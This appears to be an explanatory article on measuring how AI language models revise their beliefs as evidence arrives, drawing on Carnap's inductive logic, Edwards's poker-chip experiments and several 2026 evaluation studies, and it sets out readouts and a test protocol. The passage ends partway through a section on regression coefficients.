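# Inferring an AI system's epistemic dispositions from its responses to successive evidence

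## What an epistemic disposition is, and why one answer cannot reveal it

An epistemic disposition is a lasting tendency in how a person or machine moves from evidence to belief. Two weather forecasters with different dispositions may both put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 per cent, but if they saw the barometer fall, one would go to 90 and the other only to 65. Tonight's forecasts alone would not reveal this difference. Researchers try to learn the dispositions of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a language model, by supplying evidence a piece at a time and recording how its answers change. The concepts behind this method come from mid-twentieth-century philosophy of probability, and the laboratory procedure comes from psychologists of the 1960s who watched students guess at the contents of bags of poker chips.

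### Putting numbers on belief and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. In *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, the psychologist Ward Edwards (1966) defined a person's credence in an event as the most the person would pay now for a trustworthy promise of one dollar if the event happens. Someone who would pay at most 70 cents has a credence of 0.7. The definition also works for events that can happen only once and so have no frequency to measure, such as a particular boxer becoming the next heavyweight champion.

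A small example illustrates most of the other terms. One bag holds 70 red poker chips and 30 blue, and a second holds 30 red and 70 blue. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose a bag, then repeatedly draws a chip from it and puts it back. Before the first draw, the credence that this is the mostly red bag should be 0.5. This is the prior, the credence before a given piece of evidence. If the first chip is red, the credence should rise to 0.7. This is the posterior, the credence after that evidence, and it becomes the prior for the second chip.

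The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A red chip has a probability of 0.7 from the mostly red bag and 0.3 from the other, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3, or about 2.33. For a blue chip, the ratio is 3/7. Evidence that is equally probable either way, such as a scratch as common on chips from one bag as from the other, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change confidence in the claim.

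Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio p/(1 − p). Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Even odds times 7/3 make odds of 7 to 3, which is a credence of 0.7. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

The log-odds of a credence p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A credence of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a credence of 0.7 has 0.85 and a credence of 0.3 has −0.85. Each red chip adds 0.85 to the log-odds and each blue chip subtracts 0.85. The same red chip raises a credence of 0.5 by twenty percentage points but a credence of 0.97 by less than two, so an observer who compared the changes in credence would wrongly conclude that the second believer had almost ignored the chip.

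A sum is the same in any order, so Edwards concluded that the order in which data arrive should not affect the final opinion. This holds only if each likelihood ratio takes account of the data already received. In a murder case, for example, the suspect's left-handedness and a fatal blow from the left count for more together than their separate weights would suggest, so the likelihood ratio of the second fact depends on whether the first is already known. Chips drawn with replacement avoid this problem, which is one reason experimenters like them.

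An ideal observer is a hypothetical reasoner that applies Bayes' rule to stated assumptions, and its calculated credences serve as the standard of comparison. In the example, it assumes that the bag has one of the two stated compositions, that the bag was chosen fairly, and that each chip is replaced after it is drawn. After one red chip, its credence that the bag is mostly red is 0.7. The standard depends on these assumptions. If nine of every ten bags on the shelf were mostly blue, the ideal observer's credence should rise from 0.1 to only about 0.2 after the same red chip.

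A language model receives evidence of this kind through its prompt, the text that a user supplies. In-context learning is the model's adaptation to information in the prompt without any change to its parameters, the numbers set by training. For example, after reading a record of three coin tosses, all heads, a model may raise its stated chance of heads on the fourth from 0.5 to 0.7. In a new conversation without that record, it starts from 0.5 again, but whatever made it move to 0.7, rather than to 0.55 or 0.95, remains in its parameters.

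### Carnap's robot

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew this distinction in his 1962 paper "The Aim of Inductive Logic". French (2015) reproduces the central passages in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*. In Carnap's usage, a credence function holds a person's degrees of belief at one moment. A credibility function is a trait of the person's underlying character, a "permanent disposition for forming beliefs on the basis of his observations". It assigns a value to each hypothesis given each possible body of evidence, and the person's current credence in a hypothesis is the value given the evidence received so far.

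Carnap compared this step to one that theorists of choice had already taken. A boy who takes an ice cream cone over an apple has a momentary preference. A lasting pattern of preferences, his utility function, underlies it and also covers offers that nobody has made him yet. Beliefs likewise have a momentary layer and a lasting one, and Carnap thought it a mistake to judge rationality from the momentary one: "Beliefs without knowledge of the evidence out of which they arose tell us little."

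Real people forget and miscalculate, so Carnap asked readers to imagine a robot with organs of perception, an infallible memory and the means to process data and act. The robot's beliefs will depend on what it observes, so its designer cannot install them in advance but can install a method for forming beliefs from observations. Carnap set requirements for this method: the robot's credences must obey the laws of probability, it must revise them by Bayesian updating when it makes new observations, and its initial credences must treat any two individuals alike until evidence distinguishes them.

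Someone who tests a language model works in the opposite direction. The model is already built, with no blueprint that states its rule, so the tester has to infer the rule from the model's beliefs. Carnap's requirements described a rational robot, and an actual system may not meet them, or even follow one rule in all its answers.

In an unpublished 1957 manuscript that French found in the archives, Carnap allowed that reasoners might differ in temperament. He wrote of subjective factors that vary between people but may stay fairly stable in the same person, and suggested measuring them with a number, something like a degree of caution or an "inductive inertia". This stability is an assumption, and Carnap had been less strict about it in 1952. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* recounts that he then compared a method of induction to a saw or a car, which its owner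 may exchange if dissatisfied with it. If an AI system changed its method halfway through a test, its responses from the first half could not be used to infer the method it used in the second.

### Two predictions about a coin

The number that Carnap had in mind belongs to a family of prediction rules from his 1952 book, *The Continuum of Inductive Methods*. For an event with two outcomes, such as a coin toss, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is

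(k + L/2) / (n + L)

where k is the count of heads in n tosses so far and L, which Carnap wrote as λ, measures resistance to evidence. The formula is a weighted average in disguise. The observed share of heads, k/n, has weight n/(n + L), and the starting expectation of one half has the remaining weight, L/(n + L). A larger L therefore means a slower approach to the observed share.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* works through the special cases. With L = 0, the prediction equals the observed proportion of heads, so a single head in a single toss makes the next head certain. With L = 2, the formula becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession. In the limit of infinite L, the prediction stays at one half however the coin lands, so no learning takes place.

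Now take two systems with unknown rules and show each of them three tosses, all heads. The first predicts heads next time with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6. Solving Carnap's formula for L gives

L = (k − pn) / (p − 1/2)

where p is the system's prediction. For the first system this is (3 − 2.4)/0.3 = 2, and for the second (3 − 1.8)/0.1 = 12. Those two values fix everything else that the systems ought to say about coins:

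| Evidence so far | Prediction with L = 2 | Prediction with L = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 heads in 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 9 heads in 10 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 90 heads in 100 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The two systems are indistinguishable in the first row, although one resists evidence six times as strongly as the other, and they have nearly converged by the last row. The difference between them is visible mainly when they have seen only a little evidence.

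A credence of 0.6 without a record of the evidence does not reveal a system's disposition. It could come from a system with L = 12 that has seen three heads in three tosses, or from one with L = 2 that has seen two heads in three. Knowing the evidence lets us solve for L, but it does not test whether the system follows Carnap's rule, because after three heads in three tosses any answer between 0.5 and 1 fits the rule for some positive L. A second answer can test the rule because the first has already fixed L. If the system answered 0.6 after three heads, L is 12, and the rule predicts about 0.68 after nine heads in ten tosses. If the system then answers something close to 0.68, the inferred disposition has survived a test.

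Suppose the system answers 0.74. It may never have started from one half. A system that initially expected heads with probability 0.2, and that has L = 3, also reaches 0.6 after three heads in a row, and it predicts 0.74 after nine heads in ten tosses. That system learns quickly from an odd starting point, but it looked stubborn when we assumed a start at one half and inferred L = 12. (How much a starting expectation weighs against new observations can itself be measured.) Asking for a prediction before the first toss would have revealed the difference.

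Small measurement errors also affect the estimate of L. If the second system had answered 0.58 instead of 0.60, the inferred L would have been almost 16, and if it had answered 0.62, L would have been 9.5. The forecast for nine heads in ten would still have fallen between 0.65 and 0.71, so it can still test the system even when the estimate of L is rough.

A high L is not necessarily a fault. Most coins in circulation are close to fair, so someone who knows this has good reason to barely change their estimate after three heads. Carnap, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that for any two inductive methods there are possible worlds in which the first does better. A system's responses to the tosses can show how it learns, but judging whether it learns too slowly also requires knowing where the coin came from.

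Some dispositions also do not correspond to any value of L. The formula contains only counts, so it gives the same prediction after heads, heads, tails as after tails, heads, heads. If a system answers these two sequences differently, no value of L describes it.

### Edwards's bookbags

An experimenter needs a problem with a correct answer to show that a reasoner revises its beliefs too little. Edwards and his colleagues at the University of Michigan supplied one in the early 1960s, and most later work descends from their laboratory method. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) was a report to the United States Air Force, which wanted to know how well commanders draw conclusions from unreliable signals. The first experiment used an imitation radar display with four hypotheses and twelve kinds of observation. The students raised and lowered their probabilities in the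 right direction but never approached the certainty that the data justified. The task may have been too hard, so the group looked for the simplest one that still required people to revise an opinion, and settled on bags of poker chips.

Five students each watched an experimenter pick one of ten bags. Every bag held 100 chips, mostly red or mostly blue, in proportions of 70 to 30 in some rounds and 60 to 40 in others. The students knew the proportions and how many of the ten bags were of each kind. The experimenter drew twenty chips one at a time, replacing each, and after every draw the students gave a new probability for each kind of bag. They went through 24 such sequences and never learned which kind had been picked.

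Students were still too cautious on the simple task. Where Bayes' rule gave a probability above 0.999, they answered between 0.80 and 0.90. Edwards called this conservatism. A plainer name is underreaction, which means moving less than the ideal observer does on the same evidence. There were only five students, but each made 480 pairs of estimates, and four of the five were highly consistent across them. This consistency makes it reasonable to speak of a disposition, because scattered errors of the same average size would have been little help in predicting what a student would do next.

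The usual illustration of the size of the gap comes from Edwards (1968). A bag is equally likely to hold 70% red and 30% blue chips or the reverse, and twelve draws give eight red and four blue. The four blue chips cancel four of the red, and each of the remaining four red chips adds about 0.85 to the log-odds that the bag is mostly red. The total is about 3.4, so the credence should be about 0.97. By Edwards's account, most people say something like 0.7 or 0.8, although one red chip alone would justify 0.7.

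Edwards found that a simple model fitted the bookbag data about as well as their scatter allowed. The students behaved as if they multiplied the log of every likelihood ratio by a constant smaller than 1, called the evidence coefficient. An ideal observer's coefficient is 1. In the illustration, an answer of 0.7 implies a coefficient of 0.25 and an answer of 0.8 implies 0.41. When fifteen other students worked through sequences from 70/30 bags, their individual coefficients ran from about 0.15 to about 0.76. Summing up this research in *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013, the online edition of the 1968 chapter), Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should change them, which corresponds to coefficients between 0.5 and 0.2.

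In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) varied the conditions in three experiments. Conservatism did not depend on the starting probabilities and stayed constant as the data accumulated, as one would hope for in a lasting trait. But it shrank when each chip carried less information, and the Air Force report records that with very ambiguous data people revised their estimates by more than Bayes' rule allows. A single coefficient therefore summarises behaviour on evidence of a certain strength, and applying it to much weaker evidence could get even the direction of the error wrong.

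The coefficient also does not identify the cause. A student who combines evidence badly can produce the same numbers as one who doubts what the experimenter said about the bags. Edwards came to favour the first explanation, that people judged each chip correctly but could not combine the evidence from several chips.

### The tendencies that testers look for

Underreaction is the best-studied of several dispositions that researchers now try to infer in AI systems. An entrenched system tends to keep a view once it has adopted it, giving later evidence less weight than earlier evidence of the same strength. A deferential system changes its credences more than a statement warrants as evidence, because of who makes the statement or how firmly. An order-sensitive system reaches different final credences when the same facts arrive in a different sequence.

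In the bag example, with eight red chips and four blue, one answer can hide these differences completely. Four systems could all end on a credence of 0.7 for different reasons. The first underreacted, giving each chip a quarter of its proper weight. The second moved to 0.7 when the first chip came out red and did not move again. The third used only the latest chip, which was also red. The fourth ignored the chips and adopted the figure of a bystander who said the chance was 70 per cent.

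Recording their answers after every chip would make them easy to tell apart. The underreacting system reaches only 0.55 after the first red chip, then drifts up and down in small steps. The entrenched one stays at 0.7. The third switches between 0.7 and 0.3 with the colour of each chip, and the fourth stays at 0.5 until the bystander speaks. Real systems will mix these tendencies and add noise, and some rival explanations would still fit the whole record, but far fewer than would fit a single answer.

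These dispositions matter in practice because they affect what a system does after its first answer. Suppose one of these systems is helping a doctor find the cause of a fever and starts with the wrong disease. If it underreacts to evidence, enough test results will eventually correct it. An entrenched system may never change its answer, a deferential one will follow whichever colleague sounds most certain, and an order-sensitive one may reach a different conclusion depending on which laboratory reported first. Checking the first diagnosis would reveal none of this. The developer can inspect every one of the model's parameters, but there is currently no general method for working out from them how the system weighs a laboratory result against a colleague's opinion. Supplying the evidence step by step and observing the answers is a way to find out without such a method.

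## Choosing the evidence and a way to read the model's belief

Edwards's students watched chips being drawn from bags of known composition and gave a probability after every draw. Someone testing a language model can copy that procedure and also do things Edwards could not, such as showing different evidence to identical copies of the model. The tester must decide what evidence to use, how to deliver it and how to read the resulting credence, and each decision limits what the answers can establish.

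### Artificial or natural evidence

Chips and coins have known likelihood ratios, so the tester can calculate the ideal observer's credence and see whether a model updated too much or too little. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven language models up to 100 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and asked them to predict the next toss as the tosses accumulated. An ideal observer that starts by treating every bias as equally likely follows Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an exact probability to compare with each answer.

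In a medical test by the same group, a simulated patient describes symptoms over several messages and the model judges how urgent the case is. Nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a patient's remark that the pain comes and goes, so the researchers relied on an invariance. A patient who plays down an illness and one who dramatises it may have the same illness, so the judgement should be the same. If the judgements differ, the tester knows the model made an error, but not how much the evidence should have changed its judgement.

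For some natural evidence, people have labelled whether each sentence makes a claim more or less likely, but not by how much. Researchers can use such sentences to check whether a model's belief moves in the wrong direction, or moves more under one wording than another, but not whether the model underreacts, because the correct amount of movement is unknown.

Artificial evidence can also mislead, because a model may recognise a textbook exercise and calculate the answer, yet underreact to a laboratory report. As a compromise, Samanta and colleagues used film ratings but replaced titles and genres with anonymous labels, so the models had to infer a viewer's taste from the ratings and could not use what they knew about films. Their comparison with an ideal observer was still slightly unfair to the models, because the observer had the full distribution of ratings for each type of viewer and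 the models had only the averages. Part of the gap between them comes from that difference in information rather than from how the models update.

### One conversation or several copies

A new conversation normally starts without any record of the last one, so the tester can show the model three chips, record its answer, and then show four chips in a new conversation. Apart from random variation, each answer then depends only on the evidence in its prompt. In a running conversation, the model's earlier replies also stay in the prompt and can influence later ones. Samanta and colleagues compared the two formats on the same coin tosses and found that smaller models gave visibly different series of answers in each, though the gap shrank in larger models.

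A running conversation better predicts how an assistant will behave with users, but it mixes the model's response to evidence with its response to its own earlier words. Hiding the first answer from the model is one way to separate them. In a test about quarrels posted on Reddit, a three-billion-parameter model told an apologetic poster that they had done nothing wrong, although the site's readers had decided otherwise. That reassurance stayed in the prompt for the remaining questions. In the medical test, five of the seven models gave the correct urgency level a final probability 0.05 to 0.17 lower when they replied to a patient who reported symptoms accurately than when they just read the same facts.

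With branching, the tester can keep the conversational format and still control which evidence comes next. The tester runs a conversation up to some point, copies the text, and continues each copy with a different next item. Because the copies share everything before the branch, later differences between them come from the new item or from chance.

This matters most for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A tester who compares answers from different lines of reasoning may therefore mistake a difference in reasoning for an effect of evidence. Branching after the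 reasoning removes that difference, but the result then applies only to the reasoning that the copies share, so the tester should repeat the test from several lines of reasoning.

### Redundant items and items in steps

Two reports that trace back to one source are weaker evidence than two independent reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) describes a test with an exact answer at each of four levels of redundancy. Two sources each issue three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and every report has a 0.65 chance of being correct. The dependence between reports from one source runs from 0, where they err independently, to 1, where they are copies. The prompt includes all of this information. One report shifts the log-odds by log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, and the table gives the shift from three agreeing reports from one source as a multiple of that.

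| Dependence | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Correct credence, starting from 0.5 | Weight in Claude Haiku 5.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 2.91 |

Two stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, matched the correct weights almost exactly at the middle levels. Anthropic's smaller Haiku overcounted throughout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna undercounted, with weights of 0.67 and 0.78 at the middle levels. The weights for Haiku and Luna are only rough, because no single set of weights fitted their answers well.

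Testing Haiku on both independent and copied reports let the researchers separate general overreaction from double counting. Haiku overreacted to independent reports by about a third. It gave three copied reports nearly three times the weight they deserved, which general overreaction of that size cannot explain. The test needed copied reports to reveal the double counting and independent ones to distinguish it from overreaction.

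Shao and colleagues also tried telling the models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were in fact independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct credence. Advice on how to treat evidence leads models to follow the advice instead of showing their own tendency, so a tester who wants to observe that tendency should leave the advice out.

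The tester must still choose whether to present the evidence all at once or in steps. A single prompt with twelve chips needs only one response and yields one final credence. Asking after each chip also records how the credence changed along the way, which helps in tests for the order sensitivity that *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports in a language model. Fresh prompts that hold the first item, then the first two, then the first three give the tester the whole series of credences without showing the model its earlier answers.

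### Changes that have nothing to do with the evidence

A forecast that rises from 0.47 to 0.53 after a model reads an article may have changed by chance. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, studied systems that retrieve news and forecast the answers to 500 real questions. They ran one system, built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, twice with different random seeds and no added evidence. Its forecasts differed by 0.06 on average between the runs, and 12% crossed from one side of 0.5 to the other. Without the repeat run to measure this noise floor, a tester could have mistaken all of these differences for responses to evidence.

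The researchers then added five placebo articles per question that favoured neither outcome. These still raised the average forecast by 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the system. Simply having material on the topic may have been enough to raise forecasts. In the unaltered runs of these small models, forecasts averaged 0.20 when the system had retrieved no articles and 0.46 when it had retrieved three to five. That comparison is weaker evidence than the placebo test because questions with more news coverage may differ in other ways.

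Averaging over more questions reduces noise but not placebo effects, so the two need separate controls. If the random changes roughly follow a bell curve, a typical change of 0.06 in one forecast implies a standard error of about 0.003 in the average over 500 questions. The placebo raised the Qwen system's forecasts by 0.036, more than ten times that standard error. The tester has to measure the placebo effect with a neutral passage of the same length, on the same topic and in the same position as the real evidence, and then subtract it.

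Balancing the direction of the evidence offers further protection. Let p₊ be the credence after a supporting sentence and p₋ the credence after an opposing one. A measure of movement in the right direction is

s = (p₊ − p₋)/2

The prior cancels out of this formula, and so does any drift that both sentences cause equally. Suppose a model starts at 50%, rises to 70% after the supporting sentence and falls to 40% after the opposing one, so s is 15 points. If adding any sentence raises the model's answers by 5 points, the two sentences had equal effects, even though the model would seem to respond more to supporting evidence. Adding the neutral passage can show whether this drift occurs.

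Wording and layout also need balancing. Shao and colleagues phrased all the reports identically in half of their cases and used six equivalent phrasings in the other half. Samanta and colleagues rotated the options in multiple-choice questions so that each option appeared once in every position, which cancels a model's bias toward, say, the answer marked A.

A test with several models, wordings and readouts also produces many comparisons, and about one in twenty will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Fixing the hypotheses in advance stops the tester from choosing them to fit those chance results. Shao and colleagues registered two main tests before they sent the first formal request. One succeeded. The other tested whether grouping the reports by source would help more when they were copies than when they were independent, and the difference was only 0.0004. Without the registration,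 readers could not know whether the paper had left out a result like that.

### Four readouts

After choosing the evidence, the tester needs a way to turn the model's output into a credence. The four common methods require different kinds of access to the model and fail in different ways.

| Readout | Access needed | Common failures |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's internal probabilities for its next piece of text | Preference for certain option letters; near-certainty about a best guess; little information after written reasoning |
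| Stated probability | Text only | Round numbers; too many answers near 0 and 100; a mixture of belief and willingness to commit |
| Sampled answers | Text only, with many calls | The same answer almost every time |
| Choices with consequences | Text only, with several stakes | Sensitivity to framing; attitudes to risk |

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If the interface exposes these probabilities, one call can yield an unrounded figure for the model's belief. Many commercial systems do not expose them. The probabilities are also less useful in models that reason in writing, because the uncertainty is spread across the whole chain of reasoning and the final answer token captures only a little of it.

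The probability a model gives a token can differ from its credence in a claim. A model that has 70% credence in heads and names the likelier side will put nearly all its probability on the word "heads". Samanta and colleagues found that larger models often went much closer to 0 or 1 than the ideal observer did in the coin test, and interpreted this as updating too far. The models had to predict the next toss, so the larger ones may also have been naming the likelier side more consistently.

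Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, showed that a model can describe a distribution accurately yet fail to sample from it. They asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to produce A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, one letter per call. It produced A in all 200 calls. Asked to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Across five such tasks, they measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It was 0.03 when the model described the distribution and at least 0.43 under each of eight ways of asking it to sample. Raising the usual randomness setting could not close the gap, because on some tasks the favoured option was over a million times as probable as the next.

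Training to follow instructions seems to increase sampling error. In three families of open models, the average error was about 0.2 before instruction training and 0.34 to 0.54 after. Further training on code, without instructions, left the error about the same.

The share of "yes" answers over a hundred calls is therefore a poor estimate of the model's credence. A mismatch between the two need not be a defect in the model's beliefs. Someone who is 70% sure that a bag is mostly red should say "mostly red" every time they are asked for a best guess.

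Asking for a percentage avoids this problem and needs no special access, but people and models tend to give round numbers. Suppose a model follows Bayes' rule exactly and reports to the nearest 5%. If its credence is 0.93, it answers 95. A red chip from the bags in the first section raises the credence to 0.97, and it still answers 95. Another red chip raises it to 0.99, and the answer jumps to 100. The first chip seems to have had no effect, while the second seems to have raised the log-odds to infinity. Testers usually cap such answers, and the plan should fix the cap in advance because the choice affects the size of the measured update. A cap of 99% corresponds to log-odds of 4.6, and a cap of 99.9% to 6.9.

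A tester can infer a model's credence from its choices instead of asking for a number. For example, the tester can offer a bet that gains r points if a claim is true and loses one point if it is false. To maximize its average points, the model should accept when its credence exceeds 1/(r + 1), so the threshold is 20% when r = 4. One choice shows only which side of the threshold the credence is on, but several bets with different stakes can narrow it to a range. A refusal may also come from caution about betting, which the tester can check by presenting the same threshold in another form.

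### *Hearsay or Fact?*

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested how much a stated probability depends on how a tester words the evidence and asks for the number. Each item began with a photograph's caption and a statement about the scene. People had written one additional sentence that made the statement more likely and another that made it less likely. The prompt introduced the new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". It then asked for one percentage, or for five estimates with weights adding up to 1, which Jhang combined into a weighted average. Jhang collected priors and posteriors in separate calls. The formal study covered 15 set-ups, from models with four billion parameters to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 23,400 planned answers.

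When the model "learned" the sentence and gave a single percentage, that percentage moved in the labelled direction in all 15 set-ups, with s between 16 and 29 points. The hearsay wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of them, which is reasonable because an unnamed person's remark is weaker evidence than a fact.

Discounting cannot explain all of the results. In all seven of the set-ups that Jhang ran locally or through command-line tools, the hearsay wording also made more answers move the wrong way. In the open model OLMo-2-7B, the share of such answers rose from 16% to 22%. One item concerned two college football players. When told that the players were all ten years old, a Gemma 4 model lowered its probability for the statement from 80% to 0. When told that "someone said" this, it raised the probability to 100%, apparently because the remark was so implausible in that scene.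 The model treated the same words as different evidence under two introductions that a tester might consider interchangeable.

The way of asking mattered even more for the small models. In the three set-ups that Jhang tested first, asking for one percentage put 25% to 42% of answers within five points of 0 or 100. Asking for five estimates reduced that to between 4% and 14%, but it also reduced the response to evidence:

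| Model | Movement with one percentage | Movement with five estimates | Typical difference between two identical calls asking for one percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 points | 10.7 points | 9.6 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 points | 6.3 points | 7.7 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 points | 22.8 points | 2.3 points |

OLMo-2 seemed three times less responsive when asked for five estimates than when asked for a single percentage. With a single percentage, 16% to 29% of the new sentences left the two small models' answers unchanged, perhaps because the prior and posterior fell on the same round number. With five estimates, nearly all the new sentences changed the answers, but many moved them in the wrong direction.

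Averaging accounts for some of the lost movement. In 14 of the 15 set-ups, the estimate with the highest weight moved more than the weighted average, which moved more than the plain average. Jhang thought of this comparison only after seeing the results and labels it exploratory. In a smaller trial, two older OpenAI models recovered much of the movement when asked for five estimates without weights, but those estimates clustered together and conveyed less uncertainty.

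The last column of the table shows why single answers are risky to interpret. Depending on the set-up, between 45% and 77% of the wrong-way movements under the "learned" wording were of ten points or less, about the size of the noise in the small models. The labels are also imperfect, since only 17 of the 20 that Jhang checked matched. The study fixed its hypotheses in advance, though not in a public registry. It doesn't claim that any model moved too much or too little, because its evidence shows only which way an answer should move.

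### Whether the readouts measure the same thing

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated probabilities, token probabilities and choices do not all reflect one credence. A tester therefore cannot simply pick whichever is convenient. In the experiment, a model answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence in the answer. It learned only after the rating that it could either commit to the answer, which would go to a fictitious user, or say "I don't know".

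Kumaran scored how well each confidence measure predicted correctness and commitment. The correctness score is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The commitment score is the chance that a random committed answer has higher confidence than a random withheld one. In four models without written reasoning, on two sets of questions, verbal confidence on a labelled scale always predicted commitment better than correctness, with a median gap of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median gap was 0.02. In reasoning models, verbal confidence predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16 comparisons.

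A gap like this could arise even if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict that decision very well, even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model committed to an answer, with a median score of 0.64, but not whether the answer was correct, at 0.49. The argument depends on token probabilities capturing most of the model's evidence about whether it is right. That is plausible for these models but much less so for models that reason in writing.

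A confidence rating that predicts what a model will do is useful for inferring its beliefs, even when those beliefs are inaccurate. But a rise in stated confidence after new evidence may show that the model has become readier to stand by its answer, without its credence rising equally. Sometimes ratings are uninformative because they barely vary. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that verbal and token-based confidence each added information about when four models would abstain, so neither could replace the other.

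Smolin and Wilder offer the best evidence that a single degree of belief can nevertheless sit behind many outputs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden player in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, namely a numerical probability, a rating on a five-point scale, a choice among five ranges of probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions. The decisions included bets and instructions about the costs of errors. The researchers then assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the outputs for a case. For each decision, they fitted

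log-odds of choosing "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

where b is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. On new cases, they inferred z from some of the outputs and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. Allowing a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance available from all the other outputs together.

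Weaker models did worse, and their decisions depended on framing. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that the prompt described in terms of how bad errors would be. In such a model, a change in betting can still show which way a belief moved, but the odds at which it accepts bets do not reveal the credence itself.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Jang and colleagues asked models to act out a random process, while Smolin and Wilder asked for judgements, and a system can make sound judgements without being able to imitate a coin. Kumaran found that verbal confidence predicts a model's actions better than it predicts the truth, which is compatible with one number predicting many actions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues (2026) propose a check that connects stated probabilities to choices.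 If a stated probability contains everything the model is using, then among cases with the same stated probability, the model's choices should carry no further information about what is true. If they do, the model is acting on information that the stated probability leaves out.

Even in a strong model, a stated probability alone may not be enough to measure updating. Smolin and Wilder's predictions mostly concern differences between cases, such as a patient at high risk and one at low risk. A study of updating depends on the change within one case after one piece of evidence, which can be much smaller. A readout that ranks patients well could therefore still miss the effect of a single test result.

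### A protocol to run

The following test needs only text access and about 1,400 short calls. It measures whether a model responds to natural evidence in the right direction and whether its bets agree with its stated probabilities.

1. Write 50 short situations, each with a claim that may or may not be true. Add a supporting sentence, an opposing sentence and a neutral sentence of similar length. Ask two other people to label the directions, and replace any item on which they disagree with you. Phrase half of the claims as negatives, so that a habit of agreeing cancels out.
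2. Before running anything except a few practice items, write down the hypotheses, the smallest difference that would matter (5 points, say) and the treatment of unreadable answers.
3. Make four prompts for each claim: one without an added sentence and one with each of the three sentences. Introduce every sentence with the same words.
4. Send each prompt three times, always in a fresh conversation, and ask for one percentage with decimals allowed.
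5. In further fresh conversations, offer bets that lose 1 point if the claim is false and gain 4, 1.5, 0.67 or 0.25 points if it is true. They break even at credences of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
6. Calculate the noise from the differences between identical calls, the placebo effect from the neutral sentence, and s from the supporting and opposing sentences. Count each claim once when estimating the uncertainty, since repeated calls about one claim are not independent evidence.
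7. Compare each average percentage with the range that the bets imply.

Suppose the average answer is 50% without an added sentence, 53% with the neutral one, 66% with the supporting one and 46% with the opposing one. The placebo effect is 3 points and s is 10. Relative to the neutral sentence, the supporting one raised the answer by 13 points and the opposing one lowered it by 7. This difference is not yet evidence of a disposition, because the opposing sentences may have been weaker. Replacing the situations with draws from the 70/30 bags, for which Bayes' rule gives the answer, would show whether the movements are too small. If the model's answer is 66% but it refuses the bet that breaks even at 40%, the report should include both results, because averaging them would hide the disagreement.

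## Comparing updates with a known correct answer

A tester who can calculate the ideal observer's credence can measure how far the model's answer departs from it. Edwards used this gap to calculate his evidence coefficient. In his illustration the two bags were equally likely, so the prior log-odds were zero and the correct answer depended only on the chips. Most problems start from uneven odds, and a model can then give the wrong weight to the prior, the evidence or both.

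### Two coefficients

The standard tool is a regression that descends from a 1980 study by the economist David Grether:

final log-odds = a × prior log-odds + b × log likelihood ratio

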